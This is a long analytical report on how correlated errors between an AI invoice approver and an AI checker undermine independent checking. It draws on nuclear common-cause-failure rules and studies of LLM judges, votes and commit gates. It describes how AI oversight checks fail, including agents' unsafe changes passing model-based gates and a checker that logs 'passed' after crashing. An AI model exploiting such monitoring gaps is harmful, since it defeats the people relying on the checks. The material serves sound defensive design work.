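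The share of the approver's errors that the checker also misses is easier to use than ρ, because ρ changes with the mix of cases. Suppose the company added 9,000 genuine invoices to the test and both systems handled all of them correctly. Each system's error rate would fall to 1%, and the number of shared errors expected by chance would fall from 10 to 1. The correlation would rise from 0.44 to 0.49, although neither system had changed. The checker would still miss 50 of the approver's 100 errors.

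That share depends on which bad invoices are in the test, so they should resemble the ones the company expects to receive. The company should also calculate the share by dollar value, because a checker that stopped half of the missed invoices, but only the small ones, would save much less than half of the money.

### How many errors to collect

Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 to 300 items. The judges were wrong about a third of the time, so those items contained roughly 60 to 100 errors per judge. A system that is wrong on 1% of cases would need about 10,000 labelled cases to produce 100 errors, which is a full month of the company's invoices.

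The number of approver errors matters more than the number of invoices:

| Approver's errors | Errors the checker also misses | Approximate 95% range for the share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30% to 70% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

A perfect result on a small test is also weak evidence. If the checker caught all 30 errors in a test, it could still miss up to about 10% of such errors in general.

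The company's own records are the easiest place to find errors, such as payments that suppliers later queried. But these records only show errors that somebody noticed, and the ones nobody noticed may be harder to catch. Staff should therefore also examine a random sample of paid invoices, even though most will be correct.

### Planting faults in shared inputs

Another way to get enough errors is to create them. *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested eight model services on items containing deliberate errors. For each item, either every service got the same error or each got one drawn at random from the same pool. The services had to report the error and supply a correction in an exact format. The 1,677 usable items covered arithmetic, constraints, data extraction and instructions to software tools.

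| Result | Errors drawn separately | Same error for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of services that failed | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| Items on which at least four failed | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| Items on which all eight failed | 4.59% (77 items) | 6.98% (117 items) |

Average accuracy barely changed, and the difference could be due to chance, but the number of items that no service repaired rose by about half. A company that monitored only the average would have missed that increase.

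The evidence for this increase is weak because the study did not meet its own rule for confirming a result. The plan gave each group of tasks a fixed equal weight, but the analysis weighted every item equally. Before collecting data, Zinner also skipped a required check that there would be enough usable results, and the study fails that check in retrospect. The all-eight comparison came after the main analysis and had no correction for testing several outcomes. Some failures were only failures of format, since a service could give the right final answer without the required correction.

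The design is still worth copying. The company could put false bank accounts into a test copy of the supplier file, run the approver and the checker on invoices that use them, and count how many get past both. It could then give each system a different false entry and compare the results. The inventory identifies the supplier file, the scans, the payment policy and the text-reading software as places to plant faults. Such a test can also reveal a dependency missing from the inventory. These tests have to run in a copy that cannot send payments.

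### Watching for too much agreement

Once the checker is in use, the company will not know most of the right answers, but it can count disagreements. For yes-or-no verdicts, the disagreement rate is

p₁ + p₂ − 2P(both err).

The two systems disagree on 10% of the company's 1,000 bad invoices. With the same error rates, they would disagree on 18% if their errors were independent and on none if their errors were fully shared.

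Disagreement falls both when the systems improve and when their errors become more alike. To tell which has happened, staff have to check some of the cases on which the systems agree. Many organisations would send only disagreements to a person, which would leave shared errors unexamined. Unanimous verdicts are more reliable than split ones, since Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items and 36.9% of the others. But 9.1% is still far too high to treat a unanimous verdict as settled.

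The company should investigate unusually long runs of agreement. If the checker normally disagrees with the approver on 2% of invoices, it has only about a 2% chance of agreeing on 200 in a row. Such a run might be luck or an easy batch, but it might also mean that both systems are making the same mistake on a new invoice format, or that someone accidentally connected the checker to the approver's model. The company should count disagreements separately for each supplier and invoice format, because a cluster of unanimous errors in one of them would hardly change the overall rate.

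### Repeating the test after a model change

A measured correlation applies only to the two versions tested, so the company should repeat the test whenever either system's model, prompt or data source changes. Higher accuracy alone does not show that a change has helped. Suppose a new version of the checker misses 60 of the 1,000 bad invoices instead of 100, but still misses the same 50 that the approver also misses. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 94% and ρ rises from 0.44 to about 0.62, but the company stops no more bad payments than before.

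The company should also keep some of the labelled invoices away from the people who improve the systems and use them only to measure shared errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each program more reliable while making the programs less diverse. If the company rewrote both prompts to fix the same 50 missed invoices, the systems would do well on those 50 but might still both miss the next unfamiliar forgery.

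## Deciding whether an independent check is worth its cost

The company has now estimated what an undetected fault would cost and measured how many bad invoices a second model would also miss. It can use either of two rules to decide whether a check is worth its cost. Under the expected-value rule, the company compares the losses the check would prevent in an average year with the check's yearly cost. Under the assumed-fault rule, it assumes the common-cause fault will happen and considers only whether the result would be tolerable.

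The expected-value rule fits mainly financial losses that the organisation could absorb, while the assumed-fault rule fits harm that nobody should accept even once. Nuclear regulators apply the assumed-fault rule to the digital systems that protect reactors.

### Comparing expected values

A check is worth adding if

fault frequency × loss before detection × share of faults caught > running cost + cost of false stops + cost of any accuracy given up.

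Suppose the company expects one fault in its invoice approvals every five years, or 0.2 a year. Each fault costs €600,000, and a checker that runs on another supplier's model would catch half of these faults. The check would prevent an average of 0.2 × €600,000 × 0.5 = €60,000 in losses a year.

Running the check costs €25,000 a year. It also wrongly stops about 1% of the company's 120,000 yearly invoices. Clearing these 1,200 invoices takes €15 of staff time each, or €18,000 a year. The total cost is €43,000, which leaves a net benefit of €17,000 a year. Like the company's other figures, these are illustrative.

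The 50% comes from the earlier test, in which the checker stopped half of the bad invoices that the approver missed. The €60,000 assumes that the checker catches some faults completely and misses others completely. If it instead stopped half of the bad invoices in every fault, staff would see about eight stops a day on top of the usual three. They could then find the fault within days, which would save much more than half of the loss.

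The benefit depends heavily on how correlated the two systems' errors are. If each system misses 10% of bad invoices, the results are:

| ρ | Share caught | Losses prevented per year | Benefit after €43,000 of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | €108,000 | €65,000 |
| 0.16 | 76% | €91,000 | €48,000 |
| 0.44 | 50% | €60,000 | €17,000 |
| 0.60 | 36% | €43,000 | about zero |

Kohli measured correlations of 0.16 and 0.60 for two pairs of models, so a poor choice of checker could wipe out the whole benefit.

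Adding a check that can only stop payments doesn't reduce the approver's accuracy. But if the company instead divides the work between two models, a less accurate second model will add errors. Suppose the company moved half of its invoices to a second model that wrongly approved an extra 0.1% of them. That would add 60 wrong payments a year at €1,200 each, or €72,000 in total. The company would lose more from those everyday errors than the check would save.

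The formula also leaves out the benefit of stopping isolated errors, which have no common cause. A check that stopped 36 of these a year would cover its entire cost. The company can estimate how many occur by examining a random sample of paid invoices.

### Containment comes first

If daily reconciliation cut detection time from 30 days to 5, each fault would cost €100,000. The check would then prevent only €10,000 a year in losses from faults but still cost €43,000.

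| Option | Losses prevented per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone | €60,000 | €17,000 |
| Reconciliation alone | €100,000 | €100,000 minus the cost of reconciliation |
| Both | €110,000 | €67,000 minus the cost of reconciliation |

Once the company has reconciliation, adding the check loses it €33,000 a year, unless the check also stops enough isolated errors to make up the loss. Reconciliation alone is better than the check alone if reconciliation costs less than €83,000 a year.

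This applies only to faults that reconciliation can find. Comparing payments with orders and deliveries would reveal an invoice for goods that nobody ordered, but not a genuine invoice paid into a fraudster's account, because the order and the delivery both exist. The company would still learn of that fault only when the supplier complained.

For the emails, a check isn't worth its cost. A fault there costs about €1,250, so at one fault every five years, even a perfect check would prevent only €250 of losses a year. It would have to prevent 20 faults a year just to cover a running cost of €25,000. If it wrongly stopped 1% of replies, it would also delay 6,000 correct ones.

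### The break-even frequency

The figure of one fault every five years was a guess. The company can avoid having to guess by calculating the frequency at which the check would exactly pay for itself:

break-even frequency = yearly cost of the check/(loss per fault × share caught).

For the invoices, this is €43,000/(€600,000 × 0.5), or one fault in about seven years. Managers then only have to judge whether such faults happen more often or less often than that.

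The company can't answer this question from its own records. If faults arrive at random and the company has seen none in two years, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year (the upper 95% confidence limit). To show with the same confidence that faults are rarer than one every seven years, it would need about 21 years without a fault, and it would have replaced the model many times by then. The beta factor doesn't help either, because it only divides up a failure rate the company would already need to know.

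Even decades of failure records may not be enough to estimate reliability. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) examined failures of digital control equipment at US plants. One industry database contained 636 potentially relevant failures between 1997 and 2023. The cause was unknown for 433 of the 489 that involved hardware and for 109 of the 178 that involved software (31 involved both). The records also did not consistently include how many devices the plants had or how long they had run. Liu and colleagues therefore concluded that the data could not yet support routine estimates of reliability. For a fault that affects several functions at once, they suggest, as one alternative, calculating a bounding case, which uses an extreme value instead of an estimate.

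The risk of each change may be easier to judge. If the company installs four new model versions or prompts a year, one fault in seven years means one change in 28 introduces a fault of this size. People who have watched earlier changes go wrong may have a useful opinion about that rate.

The break-even frequency is uncertain because the loss is uncertain. The check breaks even at one fault every 18 months if each fault loses €130,000, and at one every 30 years if each loses €2.6 million. If detection takes five days, the central estimates put break-even at one fault every 14 months. Managers who doubt that faults happen that often can reject the check without agreeing on an exact frequency.

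### How nuclear regulators assume the fault

A reactor's protection system has several channels, so that one can fail without disabling the others. If they all run the same software, a hidden defect can disable them together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) tells staff how to review a plant's defences against this. It treats such faults as too unlikely to include in a plant's ordinary design basis, but it also says traditional design analysis cannot predict their likelihood. Engineers can still work out what would happen if one occurred.

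The review covers diversity and "defence in depth", which means having successive layers of protection that would all have to fail before the public came to harm. The applicant, usually a plant's owner or designer, takes these steps:

1. It ranks the system by its importance to safety. The system that shuts down the reactor ranks above a chiller that cools the control room. A system in the top category always needs a detailed analysis. The applicant can skip the analysis only for a system of the lowest importance that has no connection to a more important one, and only after showing that the plant could cope with its failure.
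2. It tries to rule the fault out. It can show that the system contains diverse parts that can each do the job alone, without sharing resources such as memory, power supplies or maintenance tools. It can also test every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. The NRC accepts other techniques if the applicant justifies them, and for less important systems it may accept a qualitative argument that failure is unlikely.
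3. It assumes that any remaining fault happens. It then works through the accidents in the plant's safety analysis with the affected functions disabled, and may use realistic assumptions about everything else. It also considers what would happen if the fault made the system act when it should not.
4. It provides a diverse backup or shows that the plant can manage without one. The backup can be an existing system, a new one or an operator's action, and it can perform a different function as long as the same fault is unlikely to affect it. Without a backup, the consequences have to stay within set limits. For events that engineers expect during a plant's life, the release of radiation must not exceed 10% of the guideline dose, and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For rarer accidents the limit is the full guideline dose, and the containment must also hold.
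5. It gives operators separate displays and manual controls for the most critical functions, such as removing heat from the core. For example, the controls can connect to the safety equipment at a point beyond anything the fault could disable. The applicant can propose another arrangement if the plant is equally safe.

Applicants can also use a risk calculation. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), NRC staff asked for this option, which could allow a plant to have no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved it with edits in May 2023. The applicant can set the probability of the fault to 1 and calculate how much this raises the yearly chances of core damage and of a large early release of radiation. The fault counts as insignificant if the first rises by less than one in a million and the second by less than one in ten million. If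 the fault is significant, the plant must have a diverse backup unless another measure is shown to be adequate.

This calculation combines parts of the two rules. It uses a figure engineers can estimate, the frequency of accidents in which the plant would need the system, and doesn't require them to estimate the frequency of the software fault.

A company that followed the same steps for a language model could rarely rule out a fault by testing, since it cannot try every possible invoice. The third step also covers failures of the check itself, which are easy to overlook. If the checker wrongly stopped every invoice, staff would notice the same day. But according to the NRC, a partial response with a false signal of success may take operators longer to correct than a total failure. The company's equivalent would be a checker that crashed but still recorded each invoice as "passed".

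### The costs of assuming the fault

An earlier dispute over shutdown systems shows the danger of waiting for an agreed frequency. Lochbaum's *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (2018), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts how the US regulator raised doubts about these systems in the mid-1960s, then exchanged studies with the industry throughout the 1970s without resolving the matter. Shutdown systems failed three times in June 1980 and twice in February 1983, and the regulator then adopted a rule. This is a critic's account, but a paper by NRC staff also describes how a review of ten years of analysis, completed in 1980, suggested that the frequency of severe events "may be unacceptably high".

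The assumed-fault rule has the opposite weakness. It ignores how unlikely a fault is, so it can justify almost any expense or block a useful change. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues) describes shared software failure as an obstacle to digital upgrades that would greatly benefit existing reactors. NEI (2023), the US nuclear industry's trade body, says the industry must overcome this problem to modernise its plants. The industry has an interest in looser rules, but keeping old equipment has risks too. A company that demanded a diverse backup for everything might likewise put off replacing a poor model with a better one.

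The NRC reduces this problem by ranking systems first, and it may loosen the requirements further. According to Power Magazine, a licensing overhaul the agency proposed in July 2026 covers risk-based alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements.

Apostolakis, who chaired an NRC advisory committee, proposed questions for judging a safety rule after the fact, including how much it reduced risk and how its actual cost compared with the original estimate. After a year, the company could judge its check in the same way by counting the bad payments it stopped that nothing else would have, and the false stops it caused.

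Nuclear regulators in Canada, the UK and the US have also published a joint paper on AI, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). It sets no requirements. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the paper's topics include how to manage an AI system based on the consequences of its failure and its level of autonomy.

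### Applying the assumed-fault rule to invoices

The company has to set a limit on the loss it could tolerate before it looks at the estimates, or it may choose a limit that fits them. Suppose it decides that no single fault may cost more than €1 million. The central estimate of €600,000 is within that limit. But if the share of cases, the time to detection and the loss per case are all at their high values, the fault costs €6.4 million.

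With detection in five days, the high values for the other two inputs give about €530,000, which is within the limit. Reconciliation would therefore be enough for the faults it can find, but it would not catch false bank accounts in the supplier file. Those would still need either a limit on payments to new accounts or a check that uses another source.

Even a deliberately high estimate can be too low. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. An electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. The assumed-fault rule means that nobody needs to know how often a fault occurs, but it makes the decision depend more on the estimate of harm. Someone who did not make the estimate should therefore try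 to describe a worse fault.

### Ruin, harms without a price and harm to outsiders

The expected-value rule can understate a loss that threatens an organisation's survival, because each euro matters more as reserves shrink. Economists often allow for this by valuing wealth by its logarithm. For an organisation with €4 million in reserves, a 1% yearly chance of losing €3 million has an expected cost of €30,000 a year, but on that assumption it would be worth paying up to about €55,000 a year to remove the risk.

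If the loss could exceed the reserves, the organisation should use the assumed-fault rule, since it might not survive to benefit from the good years. Averages would also obscure the fact that the bad quarters were worse in Hatmi's simulated organisation.

Some harms have no agreed price, but managers can still calculate what avoiding them would cost. With five-day detection, the invoice check costs €33,000 a year more than it saves. It would prevent one fault every ten years, so each prevented fault would cost a net €330,000. That would be poor value if the faults only annoyed suppliers, but it might be excellent value for a hospital whose unpaid suppliers would stop delivering medicines.

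An organisation's accounts also leave out losses that fall on other people, as Robodebt showed. Under the expected-value rule, the company should count these losses in full. That includes the harm to suppliers paid late because of a false stop, since the €15 covers only staff time.

The assumed-fault rule requires someone to decide how much harm is tolerable. When the harm would fall on outsiders, a regulator or the people affected should set the limit, because the company has a financial reason to set it too high. The owner of a nuclear plant, for example, does not choose how much radiation its neighbours must accept.

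### The case for uniformity

The advantages of using one procedure for every case are easy to overlook. Hedden and Raghavan consider greater consistency a more certain benefit than reduced bias when algorithms replace individual judgment. If the company divided its suppliers between two models, two suppliers could send near-identical invoices and get different answers.

Two equally accurate models can still treat the same invoice differently. If they disagreed on 4% of invoices, the outcome for those invoices would depend on which model happened to receive them. Using one model removes that random variation but leaves the model's own systematic errors in place.

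A single model is also simpler to audit because there is only one set of versions, prompts and logs to examine. With two models, the company has to repeat its test for shared errors whenever either changes, so four changes a year to each would mean eight tests instead of none. A second supplier would also see the company's invoices, so the security team would have another contract to review.

Most of these arguments are stronger against dividing the work than against adding a check. If every invoice goes through the same approver and checker, suppliers still get consistent treatment. Checking only invoices above a certain amount would treat suppliers differently, but by a rule the company could explain to them.

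### Which defences of monoculture apply to one company?

The best-known objection to monoculture in hiring is that a shared algorithm leads every firm to reject the same people. Besides their point about the fixed number of jobs, Hedden and Raghavan reply that once the first firm hires its top applicant, the one it ranked second may become the next firm's top choice.

Critics also worry that a shared algorithm could exclude a whole social group, because one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 separate algorithms are to all be biased against it. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms can exclude people without ranking them last. If each firm hires one person and each has a different favourite, a candidate whom every firm ranks second may not get a job. In their example with two firms, three candidates and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three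 chance of being left out, whether the firms share an algorithm or use separate ones.

The result depends on the kind of bias. If every available algorithm ranks all members of some group last, using a single algorithm is certain to exclude a group, whereas using several might not. If no algorithm has such an extreme bias, only using several could exclude a whole group.

This defence does not apply to invoices, where the number of rejections is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as a contrasting case. Every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize.

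Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. Firms with separate estimates hired better candidates than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate, but firms did best when they shared the average of the separate estimates. The advantage of separate estimates would be smaller in practice, because the simulations assumed that errors were independent, an assumption Hedden and Raghavan call implausible.

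The company could combine estimates in the same way by having several models score each invoice and averaging the scores. Hedden and Raghavan count an average shared across a market as monoculture, but averaging within one company would be a form of deliberate diversity. The company would have to pay to run several models.

Another of their replies is that competition gives firms a reason to seek out new information, because a firm can profit from finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks. The company's departments do not compete in this way, and fraudsters are the outsiders with the strongest incentive to find what the model misses.

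The objection about gaming is also more serious for the company because it faces fraudsters. Gaming means raising a score without improving what it measures, and a single algorithm gives everyone the same target. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms might not help, because an applicant could game one firm's algorithm and ignore the others. A fraudster cannot do that if every invoice has to pass both the approver and the checker. The argument for a second method is therefore stronger inside the company than across a job market, provided that one forgery does not fool both systems.

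For Hedden and Raghavan, perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm is that it may stop learning. If a good option has a few bad early results, everyone may avoid it and never discover that it is good. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality. When the people were split into several groups that learned separately, their combined results were more likely to identify the better option.

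The company could have this problem if its model rejected a type of invoice so consistently that nobody learned whether such invoices were genuine. Staff could find out by investigating a random sample of the rejections, so the company would not need a second model for this.

Hedden and Raghavan's point that problems are easier to trace with one algorithm applies here too, as long as somebody compares results across all the decision classes. But they mostly compare how well algorithms choose in normal operation. They mention the risk of total crop failure as an analogy and do not analyse a sudden fault that affects every decision at once. The company could accept their conclusions about hiring and still need a separate check on its bank details.

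## Using separate evidence and different thresholds

The company can make its invoice approvals safer by requiring a higher score from its existing model or by looking at evidence the model has not used. Requiring a higher score is easier and reduces wrong payments, but it does not provide an independent check.

### How sure should the approver be?

An evidence threshold is how much evidence, or how high a score, a decision-maker requires before acting. The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose an invoice is genuine with probability p. If it is bad, approving it loses the company €1,200, so approval has an expected cost of (1−p) × €1,200. If it is genuine, refusing it costs €15 of staff time, so refusal has an expected cost of p × €15. Approval is cheaper when

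(1−p) × 1,200 < p × 15,

which means p must be above 1,200/1,215, or about 98.8%. In general,

threshold = cost of a wrong approval/(cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal).

If the company loses 60% of any wrong payment, the threshold rises with the amount. It is about 89% for a €200 invoice and 99.9% for a €20,000 one, so a single threshold would be too strict for small invoices and too lax for large ones. The formula also treats each error separately. If the same mistake is likely to affect hundreds of other invoices, and staff can correct only a few at a time, €1,200 understates the cost of an error and the threshold should be higher.

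A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to p. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether evidence supported a claim. When they gave a confidence of 0.9 or more, they were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than when they gave 0.6 to 0.7. The company should therefore use labelled invoices, with the usual mix of genuine and bad ones, to find the score above which at least 98.8% are genuine. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 240 invoices above the score, with no bad ones among them.

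### Two thresholds on one score

Suppose the approver and the checker use the same score, but the approver requires 0.7 and the checker requires 0.9. Every invoice above 0.9 is also above 0.7, so requiring both is the same as requiring only 0.9.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 bad invoices score above 0.7 and 40 score above 0.9. The stricter threshold cuts wrong approvals from 100 to 40, although it also stops more genuine invoices. But the approver gets all 40 of those wrong too. If the two checks were independent, only about four bad invoices would pass both (10% × 4% of 1,000).

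If the checker runs the model again, the second score will differ slightly, so the thresholds no longer nest perfectly. The gain may still be tiny. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, had small language models check changes that AI agents proposed to computer systems. The system carried out unsafe changes in 33.2% of cases with one check and 33.3% with a majority vote of three runs of the same check. The rate was 44.2% both with no check and with a rule based on stated confidence.

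### New prompts and roles for the same model

Giving the checker a different prompt takes little more effort than raising the threshold. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested this with five small models as judges, prompting them both to pick the better of two answers and, separately, to score each answer. The average error correlation between two judges was 0.21 whether their prompt styles were the same or different.

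Individual models varied more, with the correlation between a single model's two versions ranging from −0.18 to 0.28. A new prompt might therefore help the company's model, but the company would need to test it to find out. The negative values came from models that behaved in opposite ways under the two prompts, which does not mean that either version was reliable. Retraining the same model with a different random seed helped very little, adding the equivalent of 0.11 independent judges.

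Ji gave three copies of the model different roles, as a sceptic, an advocate for the claim and an expert in the subject, and had them all read the same evidence. Across six datasets, the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the expert's and 0.52 with the sceptic's. On one set of Wikipedia claims, the correlation between the advocate's and the sceptic's errors was only 0.29, so telling a model to look for faults can change which errors it makes.

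Ji then tried seven sets of rewritten prompts on 120 cases. The panel got the same 49 cases wrong under the original prompts and every rewrite. The best rewrite raised accuracy from 53% to 59% by lowering the panel's threshold for giving a verdict. The whole gain came from seven cases that the panel had previously declined to decide.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared roles with simply asking again. In their procedure, two roles quote evidence for or against a claim and an auditor judges each quotation without knowing what it is supposed to show. On 300 claims with fixed evidence:

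| Procedure | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One judge | 186 |
| The same judge asked five times, with the evidence reordered | 196 |
| One judge, overruled whenever the three roles reach a verdict | 195 |
| The three roles alone | 164 |

The roles alone did worst because they reached no verdict on 132 claims. When they could overrule the judge, they added about as much as repetition did, at a similar cost. In an earlier run on 100 claims, also with one model in every role, the procedure reached 22 wrong verdicts, all on claims the single judge had also got wrong.

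One result from Pavlíček and colleagues complicates the case against different thresholds. They also varied the auditor while a larger model, which often declined to decide, filled the other roles. Using another developer's model as auditor instead of the larger model did not make the errors more independent of the larger model's own verdicts. A smaller, more decisive model from the larger model's family produced the least overlap. Two models with different levels of caution can therefore make usefully different errors, because each has its own score. But this pairing reached at most 186 correct verdicts, the same number as the smaller model alone.

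Checking with the same model can still help if the second prompt gives it a narrower job. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker can concentrate on one claim and look up a source for it, though it may miss errors in claims it never examines. For the company, "find out whose bank account this is" would be a better prompt than "check this invoice carefully", as long as the model can consult a source other than the invoice.

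### One invoice through two designs

Suppose a fraudster gets a false bank account into the supplier file and then sends a copy of a real supplier's €2,000 invoice with that account on it. The company ordered the goods and has received them. The model compares the invoice with the supplier file, finds a match and gives the invoice a score of 0.95.

In the first design, the approver requires 0.7 and the checker 0.9. Both pass the invoice, and the company pays the fraudster.

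In the second design, the check ignores the score and asks for three other pieces of evidence, each from its own source:

| Evidence | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed order | Purchasing department's records | Matches |
| Delivery record | Warehouse log | Matches |
| Bank confirmation | The bank that holds the account | Account belongs to someone else |

The company stops the payment. A fixed blocking rule could make the last comparison without any language model.

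Checks against the order and the delivery record would have passed this invoice, as would daily reconciliation. The company should therefore list the ways an invoice can be wrong and choose evidence that would reveal each one, rather than relying on the number of sources.

The sources also need separate origins. Phoning the number printed on the invoice would not confirm the account, and a delivery record can't verify the invoice if someone fills it in from that invoice. Checks can also go out of date. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, another program changed the data after the last check in 36 runs, and every policy that relied only on models then made the same 12 unsafe changes. If the company waits five days between approving an invoice and paying it, it should confirm the account just before it pays.

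### Does separate evidence help the same model?

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about companies' financial reports. In a live trial, someone asked about NVIDIA's revenue, and the system gave figures from a sample file about another chipmaker, AMD. Its automatic check passed every number because it compared the answer with the same notes the model had used to write it.

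Rajpurohit and colleagues then tested the problem directly. For each of 60 questions, they changed one figure in the passage that a small model read. Five runs of the model agreed about as often as before, but the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 50% to 0%. A check against the altered passage flagged 35% of the answers, while a check against the original flagged 77%, including all those the first check flagged. The 77% is an upper limit because they assumed that a correct original was always available. With a second model, which reasons step by step before answering, the two checks flagged 68% and 90%.

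Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of new evidence from the effect of a new model. They took 849 unsafe changes, such as altering a database after someone had withdrawn approval, and let a change through only if two votes approved it. The first vote always came from the same model reading data from the same original source as the agent's. They varied the second:

| Second vote | Unsafe changes approved |
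|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, separate source | 33.3% |
| Different model, separate source | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 41 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by 11. Both reductions depend on the faults that Zheng and colleagues chose to simulate. When only the shared source was out of date, a separate source cut the same model's wrong approvals from 91.5% to 9.8%. When every source was out of date, it cut them only from 87.4% to 80.5%.

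The table also makes the second model look more useful than it was. It rejected 62.8% of safe changes when it read the separate source, compared with 26.5% for the first model. With a separate source already in place, using the second model for one of the votes reduced the share of tasks completed safely from 45.3% to 27.5%. Some of its benefit therefore came from rejecting more changes overall, which a stricter threshold would also do.

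The advantage of separate evidence disappeared when Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on financial questions. One model rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. They concluded that a separate source helps only if the checker can use it competently. This result and Zinner's finding that changing evidence paths had less effect than changing model services give the company good reason to test its checker on delivery records before relying on it.

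The test should include believable errors. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a source's mistake more often when it matches a wrong answer that is already plausible to them. A false account number at the supplier's usual bank would therefore be a better test than a random string of digits.

### Combining two verdicts

Once the company has two verdicts, it needs a rule for combining them. It can require both to approve, let either approve, or send disagreements to a person or another system.

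Suppose each system misses 10% of bad invoices and wrongly refuses 1% of genuine ones. If their errors are independent, both miss a bad invoice 1% of the time, and at least one misses it 19% of the time (10% + 10% − 1%). In the company's test, both missed 5% of bad invoices, so at least one missed 15%. The table assumes that the third party has the same error rates and errs independently of the other two:

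| Rule | Bad invoices paid, independent errors | Bad invoices paid, company's test | Genuine invoices refused, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Either may approve | 19% | 15% | 0.01% |
| Third party decides disagreements | 2.8% | 6% | 0.03% |

Shared errors make the first combined rule worse and the second better, as Li's dependence duality implies. Using a third party is nearly as safe as requiring both approvals and wrongly refuses far fewer genuine invoices. However, the third party would have to examine about 200 invoices a month, nearly all genuine, and would never see the bad invoices that both systems approve.

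*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two rules for organisations that choose which projects to undertake. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two reviewers in turn. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it, much as an inventor turned down by one firm can try another. A polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy, but also more bad ones.

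The two systems treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree about it. In the discussion-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) suppose that each reviewer independently accepts a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. The reviewers then disagree on 2p₁(1−p₁) of good projects and 2p₂(1−p₂) of bad ones. If a share α of projects are good, each good project gains z₁ and each bad one loses z₂, the polyarchy does better when

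αz₁p₁(1−p₁) > (1−α)z₂p₂(1−p₂).

If good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the polyarchy performs better when reviewers reject good projects more often than they accept bad ones. In general, an organisation should accept projects with mixed reviews if those projects are profitable on average.

The company can apply the same test to the invoices that its approver passes and its checker stops. By its earlier estimates, the checker would stop an average of 50 bad invoices and 1,200 genuine ones a year, so 96% of the stopped invoices would be genuine. Paying them without another look would be cheaper only if more than 98.8% were genuine. The company should therefore hold these invoices, even though the checker is usually wrong about them.

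Sah and Stiglitz also let the reviewers set their own thresholds. Under their assumptions, reviewers in a hierarchy set lower ones because each knows the other will also examine the project. Lower thresholds make sense if the reviewers' errors are independent, as the model assumes. If the company lowered the approver's threshold because it now had a checker, and both systems accepted the same forgeries, it could pay more of them than before.

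An organisation can also accidentally allow a single approving verdict to be enough. If the company treats a resubmitted invoice as new, a forgery with a 10% chance of approval each time has a 27% chance of getting through in three independent attempts. The company should link each resubmission to the earlier refusal.

With more than two reviewers, the organisation has to decide how many must agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, work out the best level of consensus from the cost of each kind of error and the cost of further reviews.

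### When the combining step fails

Whatever rule the company chooses, some program or person has to apply it. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this step in their calculation of how often a system fails:

P(system fails) = v + (1−v)f,

where v is the chance that the combining step fails and f is the chance that enough of the checks fail to produce a wrong result. Adding checks may reduce f, but the system can never fail less often than v.

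In one test, three models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard codes for nine substances, ten times each. A majority vote decided which codes to keep. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. The vote was wrong once in 90 runs, so it protected the system from the Qwen model's errors but was not more accurate than GPT-5-mini alone.

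Tunctürk and colleagues then estimated how often the voting system would fail in use:

| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Middle model alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Vote, if the combining step fails 0.1% of the time | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, if the combining step fails 5% of the time | 8.3% to 10.8% |

A combining step that failed 5% of the time would therefore remove most of the vote's advantage over the middle model. With only nine substances, the true uncertainty is probably wider than these ranges.

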